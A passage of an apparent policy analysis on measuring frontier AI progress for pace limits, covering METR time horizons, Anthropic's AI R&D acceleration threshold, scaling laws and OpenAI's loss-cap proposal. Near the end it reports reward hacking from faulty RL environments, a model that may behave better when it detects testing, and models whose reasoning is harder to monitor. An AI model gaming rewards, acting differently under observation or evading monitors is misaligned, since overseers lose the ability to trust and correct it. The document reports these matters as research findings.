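| Use only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | About 30% lower for frontier models, very uncertain |
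| Include failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

The private-task result comes almost entirely from the five RE-Bench problems, which are public and on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of problem and that a few tasks can change the score a lot. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the reliance on a few tasks more harshly, arguing that a developer could raise its score by training on the tasks' topics, perhaps without meaning to. In 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, only 14 tasks covered that range, and their topics were public.

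METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any modelling decision. The choice of tasks can double or halve a result, and the published intervals include this uncertainty.

The growth rate is much more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. The measure therefore suits a limit on the pace of progress better than a fixed ceiling, but a regulator would need results from several models over many months to measure that pace. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. ErnestScribbler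 has asked METR for the data to check for this bias, which remains untested.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling represents the same gain in ability. They reanalyzed results for 26 AI models and estimated from the data how difficulty relates to the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost evenly elsewhere. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Their curves predict results on unseen tasks better than METR's do. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth over time.

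The ECI has the same problem with the size of a point, but here researchers can investigate it because they can measure human time separately. The flat stretch also lies well below today's frontier, so it mostly affects how people should read the progress of 2023 and 2024. No one knows what the relationship looks like for tasks that take several weeks.

### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on tasks relevant to automating AI research. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than anything in the old one, along with open-ended tasks that no program can score.

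On the tasks with checkable answers, the trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That agrees with the earlier results, because if the best model's horizon was 16 hours in early May, doubling at that rate would bring the longest horizon to 40 hours by the end of September. Forty hours was also the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. By March, Cotra was guessing that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which now looks too high.

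Models did less well on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

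Models have improved even at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at this, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, and such disagreements are likely when grades are borderline.

Training probably explains much of the contrast. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take months to appear and experts may still disagree about them. Automatic scoring has the same limitation, so the abilities that developers find hardest to train are also the ones that METR finds hardest to measure. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.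 Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that much more work is needed.

### Whether the result carries over to ordinary work

Critics object that METR's tasks are too tidy. The tasks are mostly software problems with complete instructions, no colleagues to consult and a definite right answer. METR largely agrees. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and that models did worse on messier tasks. Models also perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though horizon lengths differ widely between them. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

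The developers' own data also support this. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam (2026) tries to quantify the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's.

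Those ratios compare METR's measurements with the companies' only indirectly, because Naam converts each model's ECI score into an estimated time horizon, which adds error. The companies may also judge success differently from METR. Still, none of the corrections in the table comes near a factor of 33, so much of the gap is probably real.

How much the gap matters depends on whether it is stable. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if it stays constant, models will reach any given length of real work about a year and a half after they reach it on METR's tasks, and a regulator could allow for the delay. METR found similar trends in other fields, which suggests that the gap is stable. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle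 the question, but if the pattern continues, a cap based on METR's tasks would increasingly restrict models whose practical abilities had hardly changed.

Dangerous capabilities might also be ahead of the general trend. Cotra notes that AI agents have written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, when their measured horizons were still around half a day. These projects had unusually precise specifications. Breaking into a computer system also has a clear test of success, so a single horizon for all software work could understate AI's skill at it, as a general ECI score could.

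### When tasks take weeks

At the current pace, the horizon would grow from one working week to about ten within a year. Timing people on tasks that long would be very expensive. Four attempts at one 400-hour task would take 1,600 hours, most of a working year, and some of those attempts would fail. METR could rely on expert estimates instead, but these are the noisiest part of its data. In March, Cotra doubted that METR's evaluation team could create new software tasks fast enough to keep up with the models through the end of the year.

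Cotra also wonders whether the concept still makes sense for such long work. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and several people can't sensibly split it because each step depends on the last. But they can usually split a month-long project, with one person building the checkout page of a web shop while another builds the inventory system. Most projects that take years consist of many shorter tasks, and few are a single long task, like a mathematician's year of work on one conjecture.

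METR has a rule against counting bundles of separate jobs as long tasks. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Large software projects fall somewhere between a bundle of separate jobs and a single long task, so it is unclear how the rule applies to them.

If long projects are collections of short ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, and others would carry it out. The time horizon would then stop being informative just when a regulator most needed it, since going from 80 hours to a year would require better organization rather than a more capable model. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a big project rely on a shared understanding that written tickets don't capture, and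 splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested replacing the hours one person would need with "team time", the calendar time a large team would need. Under this measure, a project that 50 people can finish in a week by working in parallel counts as a week's work. The mathematician's conjecture might still count as a year, because extra people wouldn't speed it up much. Cotra says team time might be a better proxy for how hard a task is. Team time would be even harder to measure than the current version, because every timed attempt would occupy a whole team and the result would depend on how well that team was managed.

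## Measuring how fast AI speeds up its own development

A regulator needs a score for each new model to enforce a ceiling on capability. A limit on pace also requires a rate of improvement and an earlier rate to compare it with. People who propose pace limits worry mainly about AI R&D acceleration, in which AI capability improves faster because AI systems help with research and development (R&D). If each model speeds up work on the next, a company whose models look harmless today could build dangerous ones much sooner than the old trend suggests.

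Public releases are a poor guide to this rate, because developers use new models internally before they sell them and never release some of them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), someone who looks only at the scores of Anthropic's public models can argue that the company made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models' scores rules that out and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. A company under a pace limit could also appear to slow down by keeping its best model from customers while its own researchers used it.

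### Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold

Anthropic has put a rate into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

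- It observes or expects capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- AI's contribution to the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The wording is fairly strict on the company. "Expects" means it can't wait for a full year of data, and "plausible" means nobody has to prove the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

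On November 5, METR published its assessment of the same question. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's private version of Epoch's index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

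| Comparison | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine the AECI trend but can't verify the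 80% estimate.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether a company has passed 2. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. Doubling the earlier pace would take roughly 30.5 points a year, or 1.5 more than the recent trend. That difference is slightly smaller than the gap between two scores that, in dprkay's reading, belong to different versions of the same model.

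### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic gave a lower estimate in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

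METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment and saw only the public version, concludes that Anthropic has now crossed it.

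Anthropic's "not yet" and METR's "around twice" could both be correct, because part of the disagreement is about the baseline. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's current pace to its past pace. The public statement in August compared the current pace with the pace Anthropic would have today without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's pace rose from 15 points a year to 29. If METR's 80% is right, AI supplies about 11 of the extra 14 points, so Anthropic would be improving by 18 points a year without AI, and AI multiplies its pace by only 1.6. But if good ideas have become so scarce that unaided progress would have slowed to 12 points a year, AI multiplies the pace by 2.4.

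Even the historical baseline is open to dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of short posts by a pseudonymous author, argued this November that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024, with the first reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both, in which case Anthropic's speedup was the same one, only later. Epoch AI reports a faster rise in ECI scores from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Anthropic's pace looks much less remarkable when compared with the industry's pace after those dates.

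This could explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would make the 1.4 too low.

The reinforcement learning explanation also bears on the second condition, because a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing the research. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR thinks AI now keeps the pace high, but the faster pace could have lasted for other reasons, as OpenAI's also lasted. The evidence that might settle the question is redacted.

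The acceleration could be more or less than 1.9. Anthropic's engineers began to merge more code in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, so AI may already have sped up the last part of METR's baseline. In that case, the acceleration since before AI helped is greater than 1.9. On the other hand, dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores quite well. A company that normally gains 15 points a year and makes a one-off jump of 15 will gain 30 that year, as if its pace had doubled, and then 15 again the year after. A regulator with only one year of data could easily mistake the jump for a lasting increase in pace.

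### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor speedup

Cotra works backward from METR's finding and reasons that if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, the company's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, because their labor is only one of the inputs to progress.

The first step separates capability into training compute and "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for better algorithms and designs. As in Ho and colleagues' formula, the two contributions to growth add up:

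growth in capability = growth from compute + growth from algorithms

Cotra assumes that compute keeps growing as before, so algorithms must supply the entire speedup. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. Doubling progress would require four units per year. Compute would still contribute one, so algorithms would have to contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, the factor is 2.5. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would keep rising at half its recent pace if compute were frozen, which supports the upper end of the range.

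Next, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra combines the two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and assumes that they matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments stays fixed, labor has to grow as the square of the desired speedup, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labor.

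The last step assumes that ideas get harder to find. In the past, growth in staff and compute made up for this. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as fast, but the company still hires at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing speedup just to maintain the new pace. To account for several months of this, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, but calls it very uncertain.

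A tenfold labor speedup differs from a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people have to coordinate and so rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra asks readers to imagine that every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. If the speedup keeps growing as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. The squaring follows from the assumption that labor and compute matter equally. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the required labor speedup is about 6 with equal weights, less than 4 if labor has 70% of the weight, and 21 if it has 30%. The starting figure matters as much. If it is METR's 1.4 instead of 2, and compute and algorithms contribute equally, the first two steps give about 3 instead of 9.

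### Bottlenecks

Cobb–Douglas also implies that enough labor can always make up for scarce compute, which is doubtful. A training experiment that needs a week on the available chips will take a week however fast the researcher thinks. If such waiting took up 40% of a project before AI arrived, no labor speedup can make the project more than 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms already improve 2 to 3 times as fast as they used to, so a bottleneck that tight would be close to stopping any further acceleration. It would also mean that researchers needed far more than a tenfold speedup to reach the current rate, which makes AI labor a less plausible main cause. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The bottleneck argument is therefore a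 better objection to the forecast of superintelligence within a year than to the acceleration METR measured.

People have doubted even much smaller speedups. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines Anthropic's suggestion that its staff had become four times as productive. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical employees could instead work four hours for every hour that passed. The post calls this very unlikely, and its author would expect far faster AI progress if it were true. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The published data aren't enough to tell whether these skeptics underestimated the models or the later calculation contains a mistake.

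Code counts leave the size of the speedup uncertain. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing as an individual, argues that under standard economic models, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. This holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

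### What employees report

Cotra points out that the tenfold figure fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speedup at about twelvefold. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR published the best-known test of this during the period covered by its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI allowed had taken 19% longer.

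The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and newer data in METR's February 2026 update suggested that developers had probably become faster with AI. The experiment had also become harder to run, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on a randomly chosen half of their tasks.

The programmers were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and that figure is still useful. An error that size could mean that a reported 1.4-fold speedup was no speedup at all, but it would only reduce a reported 12-fold speedup to 8-fold. Nobody knows whether the error stays the same size when the speedup is larger.

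In May 2026 METR published a survey in which people reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a median of 3. METR expects the gain in speed to exceed the gain in value, which is reasonable if people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. METR's trial was recording a slowdown around March 2025, but it studied different people doing different work, so both results could be accurate. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of all the survey's estimates.

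In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

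In that case, a low answer suited the company. Under a binding limit on the pace of AI development, employees would know that a high answer could delay their next model, so a regulator would have even less reason than METR to trust a survey.

### Anthropic's three proposed measurements

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026, days after Amodei first called for slower progress. The paper describes three measurements, with methods that other developers could copy and a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

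The first is how much of AI R&D the AI does itself. Anthropic wants to detect when AI moves from a stage where it "collaborates" with people to one where "AI leads" and makes consequential decisions, such as which research direction to take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of these data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This measurement could help show what caused an acceleration, which is the second condition of Anthropic's threshold. But AI could do most of the work without doubling the pace of research if the work it took over was not the bottleneck. Someone also has to judge whether the AI led a project or merely assisted, and under a cap the company would have a stake in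 that judgment.

The second measurement is of oversight, or how well people can monitor and interrupt what AI agents do on Anthropic's systems. An agent may hand out dozens of tasks to other agents, so a person who watches only the first one can miss most of the activity. Although oversight isn't a measure of speed, measuring it could help a regulator decide what speed is tolerable, since whether a given pace is safe may depend on how good the supervision is.

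The third measurement is how Anthropic divides its compute. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", but nobody outside the company has verified this division yet. A cap on the share that goes to capabilities work, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would depend on this figure. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic says it will let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor all three measurements. It also expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together.

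## Predicting capability before a model is trained

The ECI, the time horizon and Anthropic's pace of improvement all describe models that already exist. A government that wants to stop a dangerous training run before it starts has to act on a forecast. Three groups make such forecasts, and each predicts something different. Developers predict how well one planned model will turn out. Academic researchers predict which tasks a model will complete, using its results on other tasks or the results of smaller models. Forecasting organizations predict how good the best models will be on a given date, whoever builds them.

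### Scaling laws

Before a developer commits thousands of chips to one large training run, it trains a series of small models and extrapolates from them to predict the large model's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", does the same for every other token in the test text, and averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

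Loss falls as training compute grows, along a curve of this form:

L = E + a × C^(−α)

C is the compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is never fully predictable. The value a sets how far above the floor a small model starts, and α sets how quickly the gap closes as compute increases.

Suppose a developer trains models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and measures losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, which is four fifths as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by four fifths as much as the one before, the loss will approach 0.60 but never fall below it, and a run of 10^25 FLOP, a thousand times larger than the largest experiment, should reach 0.764. The forecast is sensitive to noise. If the third loss had been 0.925 instead of 0.92, the same method would have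 predicted 0.795. Developers reduce this problem by fitting the curve to many runs that share the same data and methods.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, but less successfully. That prediction left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

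### Why predictable loss does not give predictable skills

If a task takes 50 steps and all of them must be right, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 0.5% to 8% to 61%. The model improves steadily, but anyone who measures only completed tasks will see little progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Loss is also an average over all the text, most of which is routine, so the few tokens that decide whether a proof is correct hardly affect it.

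A better choice of scale can remove some of these jumps. In the 50-step example, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls from 5.3 to 2.6 to 0.5, exactly in proportion to the negative logarithm of the single-step success rate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple used this kind of scale in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) and found that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. Their direct forecasts also extrapolated better than forecasts that predict the loss and then convert it into a score, because the errors of those two stages add up.

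Their law holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to model size, and developers often change that ratio. More generally, erratic trends in task scores are more common than clean ones, and a small change to an experiment can turn one into the other.

Changes in training data also make capability harder to predict. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's loss on one set of text relates to its loss on other text and on tasks. The relationship depended mainly on the pretraining data and the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and much less on model size and training settings. If a developer improves its data, its old conversion from loss to skill may therefore no longer apply.

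Better data is also a large part of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, with up to 10^19 FLOP, using selected pairings of public model designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because the models had learned from different data, Patel and Han couldn't compare them by their loss on a fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Frontier runs use at least a hundred thousand times as much compute, and the proportions may differ at that scale.

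### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

OpenAI's chief scientist nevertheless wants developers to agree on limits that use loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, so developers should track the predictor's quality. They would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

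机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate that followed, lists the reasons for choosing loss. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, a stage that may carry risks of its own.

Scaling laws are useful for a cap that acts before training mainly because they let a company plan a run that stays under the limit. A limit on loss also automatically lowers the amount of compute allowed as algorithms improve, which a compute ceiling does not. On the invented curve above, a loss limit of 0.80 would allow a run of about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company then found a way to reach any given loss with a sixth of the compute, the same limit would allow only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

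OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The drop from GPT-4o (0.904) to GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) would have taken six and a half years at the old rate and eleven months at the new one. An unreleased OpenAI model has a loss of 0.732.

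Some of this may be an artifact of measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the post expresses doubt about this. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and readers worry that the published figures don't correct for this. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its average loss per token is 0.90 when the passage is split into 100 tokens and 1.00 when it is split into 90. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve the tokenizer problem.

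More seriously, 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, with no acceleration of that size in the ECI. In earlier years the mismatch was reversed, and capability improved much more than loss did. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and nobody would call them similar models. The blog also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

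Pachocki names four difficulties with the proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- It is hard to compare loss between companies.
- Loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on.
- Loss misses progress made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover, of the AI Futures Project, don't think the first difficulty is serious, because a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set for every company. A shared set would settle which text to use but would still favor a company whose training data happened to resemble it, which is why Patel and Han didn't use loss in their own comparison. A broad mixture of private texts would reduce this bias. The bias matters less if each company is held only to its own past results.

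### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published the company's own loss curve in return. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute. However, loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

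The first is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the evidence, which the last column of this table compares with Epoch AI's public scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
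| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable. A loss limit of 0.89 for OpenAI would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is stronger by 12 points on Anthropic's index and nearly 10 on the public one. Epoch AI's margins of error for the two models don't overlap. The public scores also confirm that the Sonnets improved a great deal overall at the same loss. They are weaker evidence for the first of the two steps, because the October version's interval of 129 to 139 includes the June version's score.

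This evidence is strong, but it comes from the years when developers were first applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. Loss and AECI score track each other much more closely in Anthropic's more recent models. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them, from Claude Fable 5, with a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, to an unreleased model from November, with a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. On a straight line fitted to the seven, the score rises about 5.6 points for every 0.01 drop in loss. No model is more than 2.6 points from the line, which is about a month of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

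The line is easier to draw afterward than beforehand, and both quantities would tend to move together over time anyway. Even so, it suggests that a developer can forecast its next model from loss quite well as long as the rest of its training changes slowly. The forecast fails when someone invents a new training method, which is when a regulator would most want a warning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

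The second drawback is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It can change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines at the end of training, train the model partly on a different objective, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. Doing so doesn't have to make the model weaker after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A company that wanted a lower ECI score, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or cheat in ways that an auditor could more easily detect.

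Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. In a less obvious version, one token in 500 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a billion. This raises its loss by about 0.04, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger unreleased model. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and could train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. But Larsen and colleagues admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

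The third drawback concerns safety. If developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models, and could even slip ordinary next-token training into that later stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model practices tasks. If an environment's reward is badly designed, intense training can teach the model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. Anthropic has linked some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

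As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit for misaligned behavior in four models that entered the later stages of training together. According to 机器之心, the scores, where lower is better, fall as the base models get stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the strength of the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test whether extra reinforcement learning makes models worse.

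OpenAI has evidence that as loss falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. It also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat less legible than before. Kaplan acknowledges this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Kaplan responds that the AI models used as monitors will improve along with pretraining. That may be true, but nobody has shown that the monitors will keep up.

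Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss alone wouldn't be enough. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training, which could then find ways to build still smarter systems under the cap. They also worry about overhang, meaning algorithmic improvements that companies discover but can't yet use. A rival could steal these improvements, or a company could use them all at once when the limit rises. They would still welcome a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months, because a first standard could be improved later. They think other ways of slowing progress would work better.

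Kaplan's counterproposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds several other measures, as 机器之心 describes them:

- a general capability score such as the ECI, taken after all training is finished
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it

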